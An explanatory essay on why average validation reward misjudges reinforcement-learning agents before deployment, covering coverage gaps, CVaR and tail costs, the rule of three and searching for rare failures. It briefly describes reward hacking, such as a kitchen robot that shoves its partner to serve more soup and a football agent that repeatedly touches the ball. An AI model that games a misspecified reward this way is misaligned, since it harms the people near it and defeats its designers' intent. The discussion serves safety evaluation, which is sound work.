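# Why average validation reward is not enough to judge a reinforcement-learning agent before deployment

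## What average validation reward measures

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more of them. Before deploying a trained agent, developers usually judge it by its average validation reward, which is the mean reward it earns across a batch of trial episodes that were not used in training. This average is a fair guide to how well the agent handles ordinary situations, but a much weaker guide to what it will do in rare or new ones, which can matter more when the agent works near people.

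### The vocabulary, with a kitchen robot

Suppose a robot makes soup beside a person in a small kitchen. The kitchen's *state* at any moment includes where the robot and the person stand, what is in each pot, and which bowls are clean. Once a second the robot picks an *action*, such as taking a step, lifting a bowl or waiting. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns what it observes into a choice of action. In practice, this rule is usually a neural network. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often simplify by assuming that the observation reveals the whole state. This is rarely true when a robot works beside a person, because the robot can see that the person has put down a ladle but not what the person means to do next.

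After each action comes a *reward*, a number that the designers chose in order to encourage the behaviour they want. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for every bowl of soup that the pair serve, and nothing for anything else. An *episode* is one complete run, here a five-minute shift, after which someone resets the kitchen. The *return*, G, is the total reward of one episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

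Here r₀ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes earlier rewards count for more. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a policy that takes longer to earn it scores slightly less. When every episode has the same known length, designers can set γ to 1. The kitchen robot's return is then ten times the number of bowls.

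### Expected return and its sample mean

No two shifts go quite the same way. The person may be a trained cook or a beginner, and the clean bowls may be at the wrong end of the counter. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of variation with a *context*: whatever stays fixed during an episode but can change between episodes. In a video game the context is the level. For a self-driving car it includes the city and the weather, and in medicine it is the patient. For the robot it is the layout of the kitchen, the starting positions and the partner. (A partner with settled habits is, from the robot's side, one more part of the environment.)

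Let D be a distribution over contexts, which for a finite list means the possible contexts together with the probability D(c) of each. The expected return of policy π under D is

J(π; D) = Σ D(c) × E[G | π, c], summing over all contexts c

where E[G | π, c] is the average return that π would earn if it replayed context c endlessly. The inner average is there because chance also operates within an episode: a pot boils early, the person hesitates, the policy itself may choose at random between two actions.

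J depends on the distribution of partners as well as on the robot, and the distribution is easier to forget. Suppose the robot averages 80 points with trained cooks and 50 with beginners. If nine partners in ten are trained, J is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77. If only half are, J is 65 for the same robot. Jiang and Yang (2026) make the same point about simulated aircraft landings in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*. A controller's reliability is relative to a stated distribution of wind, sensor noise and starting speeds, and may be quite different under another.

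Nobody can compute J exactly for a kitchen of any interest, so developers estimate it. They draw N contexts from a validation distribution, V, run one episode in each, and take the mean:

average validation reward = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

Five shifts that return 80, 70, 90, 80 and 60 points give an average of 76. If the draws are independent, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that the averages of repeated batches would center on J(π; V). Those averages can still vary widely, and *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such sampled returns as unbiased but high-variance.

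*Position* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) describes how researchers freeze the policy every few training steps, run it in new instances of the environment and average the returns. They can also save each frozen policy that outperforms all earlier ones and output the best one at the end. Most reinforcement-learning papers report rollouts of this kind.

While it learns, an agent deliberately tries actions it is unsure about, but evaluation normally freezes the policy and switches this exploration off. Vandergrift and colleagues compared scores with and without freezing for two standard algorithms, DQN and SAC, and the frozen policies scored somewhat higher than the same agents did while learning. The frozen score is the relevant one for a robot that stops learning before it leaves the factory, but it leaves out the effects of exploration for a robot that keeps learning in a customer's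 kitchen. Vandergrift and colleagues give the example of an agent that doses chemicals in a water treatment plant, where an exploratory action could damage the system even though the frozen policy would never take it.

It also matters that the policy under evaluation plays the episodes itself. Developers could instead reuse the returns logged during training, but those come from earlier versions of the policy, so their average mixes the performance of different versions. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches. Estimates from validation episodes stayed much closer to the true value than estimates from training returns, even with very few episodes.

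### Training, validation and test episodes

In most of machine learning, developers divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, choose between models on the validation set, and keep the test set for a final measurement. Reinforcement learning in a simulator has no such dataset, so developers divide contexts instead, usually by seed, the number that fixes a simulator's random choices. *TANDEM* (2026), a paper on training several agents together, uses roughly 12,000 distinct worlds for training and 30 episodes for validation (50 for a wildfire task). Every result it reports comes from another 100 episodes, on seeds used in neither training nor validation.

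Researchers use validation for different purposes. *Distributed Ensembles of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Electricity Control* (2022) uses the validation score to select the best agent and the test score to approximate its true score, whereas the *TANDEM* protocol uses validation only to draw progress curves, not to choose a version of the agent. The electricity paper also notes that many projects look only at training reward, and Kirk and colleagues point out that much research relies on the Atari and MuJoCo benchmarks, which evaluate a policy on exactly the environment it trained on.

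A separate test set is needed because the highest validation average among several saved versions tends to overestimate that version's expected return. Suppose a developer has saved twenty versions of the kitchen robot, all with the same expected return of 77. Their validation averages will still differ, with one at 72 and the highest at 83, and the developer who keeps the top scorer will believe its expected return is 83. Running it on fresh test episodes would give an estimate of around 77. Those episodes don't correct a poor choice of V, though, because the test seeds normally feed the same simulator as the validation seeds.

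Average reward on separate episodes became the standard measure for good reasons. Developers can collect it in a simulator, where nothing breaks, nobody gets burnt, and many copies can run at once. It also makes agents easy to compare, because two agents can face the same hundred contexts and each receive a single score. Most importantly, it is tied directly to the training objective. Murphy defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected return over starting states, and one large group of algorithms adjusts the network's weights to increase J directly. Validation measures the same J on new draws, using a reward function that the designers have already written, so it requires no further judgement about what good behaviour is. The result is also enough to reject an agent that clearly fails, such as a robot that cannot make soup, because its score will be close to zero.

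### What must hold for the number to predict deployment

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, asked what developers should measure if they cannot rely on average training or validation reward. They studied agents that work alongside people, testing them in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. They wanted to measure robustness, the degree to which an agent still behaves acceptably in unusual or new circumstances.

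A developer who sees an average of 76 and concludes that the robot is ready for customers is relying on four assumptions.

1. The mean is the quantity that matters. A customer who cares about total output over a year may well be content with it. A customer who cares about the single worst shift will not be.
2. N is large enough. Jiang and Yang observe that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 produce the same success rate, yet justify very different degrees of confidence.
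3. The validation distribution covers what deployment contains, and in roughly the right proportions. V nearly always comes from a stand-in. It may be the real environment with a hand-picked set of starting states, or it may be a separate simulation that only approximates the real one.
4. Deployment leaves that distribution unchanged. People who share a kitchen with a robot may start to work differently because it is there.

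A little algebra shows how the last three fit together. Write U for the deployment distribution, meaning the contexts that the robot meets once it is in use, including people's reactions to it. Write U₀ for what the same kitchens would have presented if nobody had changed their habits on the robot's account. Then

J(π; U) − average validation reward = sampling error + coverage gap + reaction

where

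- sampling error = J(π; V) − average validation reward
- coverage gap = J(π; U₀) − J(π; V)
- reaction = J(π; U) − J(π; U₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. A larger N tends to shrink the sampling error but doesn't change the other two terms. The coverage gap depends on how well the simulator matches real kitchens. The reaction term is zero unless the environment is *performative*, meaning its rewards or dynamics change in response to the deployed policy.

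The equation has no term for the assumption about the mean. Even if all three errors were zero and the developer knew the robot's exact average return in real kitchens, they still wouldn't know whether the robot spills boiling soup on someone's arm in one shift out of ten thousand. For the same reason, a small coverage gap is weak evidence of good coverage. V can omit a situation entirely and still give nearly the right mean if that situation is rare enough.

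### Edge cases, novel situations and bad reward functions

An agent that scores well on average can still fail for several different reasons, and the remedies differ.

An *edge case* is a situation that the validation distribution allows but rarely produces. For example, one simulated partner in 500 might stop for a minute to answer the phone, and the robot, which has learnt to wait for its partner's next move, would wait too. The developer will probably not see this in 30 validation episodes, but almost certainly will in several thousand.

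A *novel situation* is one that appears in neither V nor training. If nobody wrote a dog into the simulator, no number of episodes will show what the robot does when a dog lies down in front of the stove. The phone call and the dog may look alike to the developer, since neither turned up in validation, but more sampling helps only with the phone call. Whether a situation is novel or an edge case also depends on V, so once someone adds dogs to the simulator, even at a low frequency, the dog becomes an edge case.

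A badly chosen reward function is a separate fault, and it can cause bad behaviour even in ordinary situations. The kitchen robot earns 10 points a bowl and loses nothing for shoving, so it may learn to barge an ordinary partner away from the sink in every validation episode, which would raise its average reward. This general problem is called reward hacking, which Murphy describes as an agent maximising a misspecified reward and so producing something the user did not want. He also gives the milder example of a football-playing agent that receives a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

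Looking at the bad episode's return by itself can distinguish the two faults. When the robot freezes during the phone call, few bowls go out and the return is low. That low return is among the N numbers, even if the average hides it. When the robot shoves its partner and serves more soup, the return is high, so no statistic of the returns, not even the minimum, will reveal the problem. The two faults can also occur together, as when the dog finally appears and the reward function doesn't penalize stepping on it. Detecting a failure that the reward doesn't penalize requires a definition of failure that doesn't depend on the reward. Jiang and Yang, for example, count a landing as safe only if position, speed, pitch angle and leg contact all fall within set limits at touchdown, whatever reward the controller collected on the way down.

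## How an acceptable average can hide bad episodes

The first of the four assumptions was that the mean is what matters. Even a developer who knows the exact mean could approve a policy and regret it after looking at the individual episodes.

### Several summaries of the same hundred episodes

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents under safety limits, usually record two totals per episode, the return and the *cost*. The cost counts undesirable events, and the designers want to keep it within a *budget*. The kitchen robot might incur a cost of 10 for each second it holds a hot pan within reach of its partner's arm. Suppose the budget is 25 per shift, and three robots work 100 shifts each.

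| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 10 in every shift | 0 in 90 shifts, 100 in 10 | 0 in 99 shifts, 1,000 in one |
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 95% quantile | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Worst observed | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate (cost above 25) | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Robot B's numbers come from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), which uses them to show how little a limit on mean cost guarantees. All three robots meet the budget on average, but B exceeds it fourfold in one shift out of ten.

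The 95% *quantile* is the smallest cost that at least 95% of episodes do not exceed. With 100 episodes, it is the 95th cost in ascending order. It does not depend on how large the five highest costs are, which is why robot C gets a perfect 0. The *worst observed* cost does reveal C's terrible shift, but it can rise and never fall as the developer runs more episodes, so it can't fairly compare robots with different amounts of testing. The *failure rate* is the share of episodes that end in a defined failure, and it estimates the failure probability. It ignores severity, so a cost of 26 and a cost of 1,000 each count as one failure.

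CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average outcome in the worst stated fraction of episodes. For a fraction α and a cost C, the definition is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where q(u) is the u-quantile of the cost. The integral adds up the quantiles across the worst fraction, and dividing by α turns the sum into an average. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, the estimate is simple. Sort the costs from lowest to highest and average the last ten:

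estimated CVaR₀.₁ = (C₍₉₁₎ + C₍₉₂₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎) / 10

For returns, where low numbers are bad, the developer averages the lowest ten instead. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines CVaR as the expected return given that the return is at or below the α-quantile. The two definitions agree when outcomes vary smoothly, but they can give very different results when episodes tie. Suppose 95 episodes have a cost of 0 and five have a cost of 100. The ten worst average 50. The conditional definition averages every episode at or above the 90% quantile, which is 0 here, so it includes all 100 episodes and gives the plain mean of 5.

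CVaR is still an average, so it can also hide bad episodes. Robots B and C have the same CVaR, although one has ten moderately bad shifts and the other has a single disaster. When failures are so rare that every episode with a nonzero cost falls in the worst tenth, CVaR is exactly ten times the mean, so it ranks such policies just as the mean does. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes the equivalent fact for returns. For such policies, a CVaR limit of 25 is the same as a mean limit of 2.5, which improves on the original mean budget only by being stricter.

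### Five safe-learning algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming measured the gap between the mean cost of trained policies and the cost of their worst episodes. They tested five standard algorithms that maximise return while trying to keep mean cost within a budget. The tests were navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, each violation adds 1 to the cost for every step it lasts, and the budget is 25. After training, they ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. They call a policy *tail-safe* if its CVaR, the mean cost of its worst 10% of episodes, is no more than 25.

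On the task called PointGoal1 they could compare all five algorithms:

| Algorithm | Training runs | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO's mean cost of 19 meets the budget, but its worst episodes average 139. A developer who checked only mean cost would have passed it on safety, though its return of 2.9 might well have ruled it out anyway. The three algorithms with the highest returns failed both criteria. Their mean costs were around twice the budget, so checking mean cost alone would have been enough to fail them on safety.

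The other two tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1, were harder. Two algorithms were run on each, with mean costs of 51 to 87 and tail costs of 246 to 455. Across all three tasks, the tail costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, and no policy was tail-safe. But in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the mean also exceeded the budget, so the tail added only how far over budget the worst episodes went.

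The gap is clearer on another task, PointPush1. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76. OQ-SAC, an algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work to penalise tail cost, had a mean of 20 and a tail of 204. Allowing for rounding, that is the largest tail possible with a mean of 20, so practically all of its cost must have come from a tenth of its episodes. Neither policy achieved much, with mean returns of about zero.

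Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter training constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs, and none produced a tail-safe policy. The first kind optimized return only in states from which a learned model predicted that the policy could stay safe. The second gave the policy its remaining budget as an extra input and replaced the reward with a penalty once the budget was exceeded. The third weighted cost according to the worst recent training episodes. The fourth predicted the tail of future cost for every state and action. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, while CVaR stayed above roughly 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1.

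Results were different on locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to run without breaking a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run for three of the four bodies, and in four of five runs for the other, where the fifth run had a tail cost of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, OQ-SAC earned a reward of 2,868 with a tail cost of 0, whereas PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,146 with a tail cost of 581. A variant of OQ-SAC that penalised only mean cost was also tail-safe on the two bodies where Tetteh and Fleming tried it, so attention to the tail was not the reason for the difference, or at least not the only reason. Some standard algorithms were also tail-safe when trained towards a mean cost of 10 or 5 instead of 25, though with only one run each. A low enough mean guarantees a safe tail, because the CVaR of the worst 10% can't exceed ten times the mean cost.

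Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when a policy can often be safe and successful in the same episode. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 of its HalfCheetah episodes, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1 it sometimes combined safety with a high return, but only 7% of its episodes were safe. Their explanation is plausible, but they point out that the data can't separate it from other differences between running and navigating, since every success was a locomotion task and every failure a navigation task. Most results also come from three training runs, some from one, and each run's CVaR averages just ten episodes. These small samples probably don't change the verdict when tails are four or more times the budget, but the order of the algorithms is much less certain.

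Improving an agent's worst episodes doesn't have to lower its mean score. *RAMAC* (2025), a paper on agents that learn from a fixed dataset, varied the fraction of worst outcomes that training emphasised. On one HalfCheetah dataset, scores in the worst episodes changed while the mean barely moved. On a dataset for a different simulated walker, both improved, apparently because disastrous episodes were common enough to lower the mean.

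### When the tail measures disagree

Robots B and C showed that one agent can fail less often than another but more severely, and this also happens with trained policies. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1 and trained one policy for each setting. With two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within budget and the CVaR was 116. With four hazards, only 62% did, but the CVaR was lower, at 82.

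*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) reports a sharper conflict. Five agents defend a simulated company network against an intruder for 500 steps. One policy, MAPPO-GAT, was trained on security reward alone, and another, C-MAPPO-GAT, was trained on the same reward with limits on how much the agents may disrupt the company's work. Silva counts an episode as catastrophic if its mean alert level exceeds 8, a sign that the intruder has compromised many machines at once.

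In 600 episodes, the constrained policy had no catastrophes, while the reward-only policy had them in 3.5% of episodes. But the constrained policy did worse on CVaR, the average over the worst tenth of episodes, scoring −9,694 against −5,864 for the reward-only policy. CVaR here is based on the security reward, which was also lower for the constrained policy across all episodes (a mean of −6,992 against −3,979), while the catastrophe rate is based on alerts.

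Neither of them covers the disruption that the constraints were meant to limit. Silva allowed 50 restorations per episode, each of which takes a machine offline. The reward-only policy averaged 355 and exceeded the limit in every episode, while the constrained policy averaged 15.5 and exceeded it in two of 600 episodes. A third policy, ACD³-GAT, averaged 48.2, just inside the limit, but exceeded it in 13.8% of episodes.

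The same results are a good reason to keep average reward in the assessment. Silva included a baseline that does nothing. Over 140 episodes it had no catastrophes and no restorations, and both its mean return (−6,792) and its CVaR (−8,984) were slightly better than the constrained policy's. Judging by the limits alone would make the constrained policy look successful, even though its returns provide no evidence that it defends the network better than doing nothing.

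### Variation between episodes and between training runs

A developer who trains the same algorithm twice, changing only the random seed, can get two policies of very different quality. Chan and colleagues therefore proposed measuring variation at several levels. They compare episodes of a finished policy, compare the final performance of an algorithm's separate training runs, and track performance over time within a single run. At each level they measure spread with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles, and risk with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. Within a run, they apply CVaR to drops between one evaluation and the next and to drops from the best level so far.

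A measure of spread can miss the risk of bad episodes. Robot B's interquartile range is 0 because the middle half of its shifts are all perfect, but a tenth of its shifts go badly.

Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on controlling simulated bodies, with 30 training runs per task and 30 episodes for each final policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but their final policies did relatively poorly on both spread and risk. Their medians were similar, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a higher median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. These comparisons rank the algorithms after dividing each measure by the algorithm's typical performance. They show that the best performer is often not the steadiest, but they don't show whether its bad episodes would matter.

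Someone about to ship one particular policy will care most about variation between its episodes. Variation between training runs matters more to a company that plans to retrain every month. (Repeated-run measures of a similar kind now exist for language-model agents.)

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, used these measures to compare reward functions. They trained 25 policies with each reward function in each setting, ran every policy for 1,000 episodes, and counted how many machines an attacker had compromised at the worst moment of each step. This count doesn't depend on the reward used in training. In the MiniCAGE simulator, a simple reward given only while the attacker remains contained produced the best average, with 1.29 machines compromised against 1.41 for the simulator's standard reward. But in the worst 5% of cases the simple reward did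 worse than the standard one, with 3.11 machines compromised against 2.02.

In their other simulator, Yawning Titan, a closely related simple reward did best both on average (2.00 machines) and in the worst cases (2.16). The more elaborate rewards had more than 6 on each measure. Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards produce lower-risk policies, which fits the Yawning Titan results better than the MiniCAGE ones. Either result supports their advice to report CVaR and run-to-run variation alongside the average. They also caution that real attackers adapt and, unlike the simulated ones, don't take turns.

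### The case for the mean

A serious objection to all these extra measures is that some operators need only the expected value. This is true of an operator who is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a certain 10 points and an even chance of 0 or 20, and who has assigned the right value to every outcome. Suppose the kitchen robot burns someone once in 10,000 shifts, and the right penalty for a burn is 200,000 points. Then burns take 20 points off the expected return of every shift, and a robot whose expected return seemed to be 77 has an expected return of 57. The mean already includes the bad episodes at their proper weight. Over millions of shifts, the operator's total will come close to the number of shifts times that mean, so accepting a lower mean to improve the worst tenth of shifts would only lower that total.

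A 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supports this view. It shows that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, they choose as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the theorem as the formal basis for maximising expected utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) extends it to reinforcement learning, adding one axiom for rewards that depend only on the agent's most immediate experience.

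CVaR violates the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two gambles should stay the same if the same unrelated outcome replaces part of both. Suppose the worst tenth of shifts costs an average of 10 with robot A and 100 with robot B, so A has the better CVaR. Now suppose that, with either robot, one shift in ten brings a power cut that costs 1,000. The worst tenth then consists entirely of power cuts, and both robots have the same CVaR, even though B is as erratic as before in the other shifts. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the same axiom gives reason to doubt how widely the theorem applies, because it excludes risk-sensitive goals. The paper cites the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices in which people favour certainty in a way that no expected utility can reproduce.

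Even if one accepts the axioms, they justify averaging *utility*, which need not be the same as reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of preferring a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. An expected-utility maximiser can consistently choose the 5 if each extra point is worth less than the one before. But Skalse and Abate prove that such a utility, because it is a nonlinear function of total return, can't in general be rewritten as an ordinary reward for individual states and actions. The designer has to add the running total to the state or use a specialised algorithm. Without either change, an agent that maximises average reward is risk-neutral in whatever units the designer picked.

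The assumption that the reward function penalises harms correctly is even harder to meet. The kitchen robot's reward function has no penalty for a burn. In Silva's study, the security reward favoured policies that broke the limit on restorations in every episode. Estimating the mean reward more accurately does not help when the reward function leaves out a harm.

Average reward also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. If an agent burns a cook's arm in one of 10,000 shifts, the operator still collects the proceeds of all 10,000, while the cook gets nothing from the other 9,999. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can reproduce a preference over several objectives only if that preference is a weighted sum of them. They compare this to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of different individuals. A single reward therefore generally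 can't express a rule that judges a policy by how the worst-off person fares. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions will reply that a weighted sum is the right way to treat people, and validation runs can't settle that ethical disagreement.

Finally, some losses can't be made up on later shifts, as the operator's argument requires. A fatal accident that closes a small firm leaves it no later shifts, and the person who died has none either. One response is to give safety strict priority and let output decide only between equally safe policies. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* develops an axiomatic framework for such orderings, which Skalse and Abate prove a single reward can almost never express. Taken literally, though, strict priority means that the smallest reduction in burns outweighs any amount of soup, so the best robot is one that never picks up a pan. A developer can avoid that extreme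 by setting a limit on the tail and using average reward to choose among the policies that meet it. Choosing the limit and the fraction of episodes that counts as the tail also sets a trade-off between safety and output, though a more visible one.

### A tail belongs to its distribution

A CVaR computed from validation episodes describes only the validation distribution, and it can be more sensitive than the mean to the mix of episodes. Take the robot that averages 80 points with trained cooks and 50 with beginners. Suppose its shifts with trained cooks always return 80, while four beginner shifts in five return 60 and the fifth returns 10. If one validation partner in ten is a beginner, the beginner shifts make up the worst tenth, so the mean is 77 and the CVaR is 50. If half of the real customers are beginners, the shifts that return 10 make up the worst tenth, so the mean falls to 65 and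 the CVaR to 10. Neither validation figure accounts for situations missing from the simulator, such as the dog in front of the stove.

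## How many episodes it takes to see a rare failure

The second assumption was that N, the number of validation episodes, is large enough. Suppose the simulator is perfect, so the validation distribution equals the deployment distribution and people behave the same whether or not the robot is there. A developer can still approve a dangerous robot if none of the N episodes is dangerous.

### The rule of three

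Let p be the failure probability, the chance that an episode ends in a defined failure. If episodes are independent, each one is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all N are clean is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The approximation is very close when p is small. If one shift in 500 includes the phone call that makes the robot freeze, a validation run of 30 shifts has a 0.998³⁰, or 94%, chance of missing the problem. A run of 1,500 shifts has a 5% chance of missing it.

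In practice the developer knows N and wants to know p. The usual convention is to find the p at which a clean run would have had a probability of just 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A developer needs about 3/p failure-free episodes to claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Equivalently, N failure-free episodes give an upper limit of about 3/N. For the aircraft landings that Jiang and Yang compared, the exact upper limit is 26% after 10 safe landings out of 10 and 1.5% after 200 out of 200.

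The 95% means that if p were at or above the limit, at most 5% of tests this long would show no failures. It isn't the probability that this robot is safe, which also depends on how plausible its safety was before the test.

If one episode fails, the number of episodes required rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p. If the developer then retrains the robot to fix the fault, the count starts again because the policy is new. The episodes also have to be independent draws from the validation distribution. A hundred shifts without a failure, all with one partner in one kitchen, are weak evidence of how the robot will perform with other partners.

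### A correct price does not rescue the average

The argument for using mean reward depended on the reward function giving every harm the right penalty. Even if it does, the developer has only an average return over N episodes, not the expected return, and that average includes a failure's penalty only if the failure occurs in one of those episodes.

Suppose an episode that succeeds pays 100 points, an episode that fails costs 10 million, and p is 1/110,000. The prices are made up, but Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured this failure probability in a simulated humanoid trained to stand. The expected return is

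J = 100 × (1 − p) − 10,000,000 × p ≈ 100 − 91 = 9

Now the developer validates the agent on 10,000 episodes.

| Failures among 10,000 episodes | Probability | Average validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 100 |
| One | 8.3% | −900 |
| Two or more | 0.4% | −1,900 or lower |

The estimate is unbiased, since these averages, weighted by their probabilities, come to 9. Yet no batch can produce an average near 9, and about 91% of batches average exactly 100. Every return in those batches is 100, so the estimated standard error is zero and the error bar gives no sign of the rare failure.

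If a more cautious agent always earned 95, its expected return would be over ten times this agent's, yet a developer who compared the two agents' average validation rewards would choose the wrong one 91% of the time. Running more episodes helps, but slowly, because a single return has a standard deviation of about 30,000 points. It takes around 11 million episodes to bring the standard error of the average down to 9 points.

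Uesato and colleagues make the general point with Hoeffding's inequality, a guarantee for averages of bounded quantities. If returns lie in a range of width a, the average will overstate the true mean by more than ε with probability at most δ, provided that

N ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

The required N grows with the square of the range. Raising the penalty for a failure from zero to 10 million widens the range 100,000-fold and multiplies the required N by 10 billion. This N is a worst-case guarantee, so it is far more pessimistic than the 11 million above.

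A developer can do better by estimating the failure probability p separately and then applying the penalty for each failure. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, p could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three. If each failure loses 10 million points, the expected return could be anywhere from 100 down to about −2,900. This range represents the uncertainty much better than an estimate of 100 with no error.

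### Driving to Safety

The best-known use of this arithmetic is for self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock treated every mile as a trial. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

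Estimating the death rate to within 20% is harder, because it would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. More common events need much less driving. Reported crashes happened 190 times per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish a fatality rate before the cars went on sale.

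Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since reported over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

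This simple count is strong evidence, but the company collected the data on public roads after deployment, so it doesn't solve the problem of deciding whether to deploy.

### Searching where weaker agents failed

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed choosing the test episodes instead of drawing them at random. They studied two kinds of agent. One drove a car around simulated racetracks whose shape varied between episodes, and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing from various starting poses, and failed if it fell. They had already made both agents more reliable than standard training would have. For example, they trained the drivers on sharper bends than the test contained, which cut failures roughly 20-fold.

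Training a humanoid agent took just under 300,000 episodes. The typical agent failed once in 110,000 episodes, so testers would need more than 300,000 random episodes, more than training took, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

One solution is to train a second network to predict which starting conditions are dangerous, then test the agent on those. The predictor needs examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. One way around this shortage is to extrapolate from episodes that came close to failing. Uesato and colleagues instead used failures from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. The training log records each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random exploration was switched on, and whether the agent failed. They discarded the beginning of the log, when the agent failed very often, and trained the predictor on the rest,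 which required no additional episodes. Given a starting condition x, the predictor outputs f(x), an estimate of the chance that the finished agent fails from there.

They use a simplified case to explain why this can work. Suppose the chance of failure is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the clumsiness of the agent. If an earlier version was 100 times as clumsy, its log contains 100 times as many failures, which the predictor can use to learn what makes a condition difficult. The predictor may badly misjudge how clumsy the finished agent is, but this does little harm because the method depends only on how the starting conditions compare.

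The goal of *failure search* is to find any failure as quickly as possible. The program draws 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and runs one episode from whichever has the highest f(x). If the agent survives, the program draws a new set and tries again. This saves time because evaluating f is much faster than simulating an episode. If f were exactly right, the fastest approach would be to keep repeating the most dangerous condition. Drawing new sets protects against the predictor being wrong about that condition.

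Uesato and colleagues tested five driving agents and five humanoid agents. Their search took a median of 5 episodes to find a failure in driving, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and 33 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 110,000. When the two methods were compared on each agent separately, the median reduction in episodes was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

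They also tried replaying the starting poses from which the humanoid had fallen during training, which took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one of the five agents, this found no failures, because the agent had learnt to handle those poses but still fell from others.

The search picks only starting conditions that the validation distribution already allows, so it is a much more limited adversary than an opponent trained to beat the agent.

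### From a found failure to a failure probability

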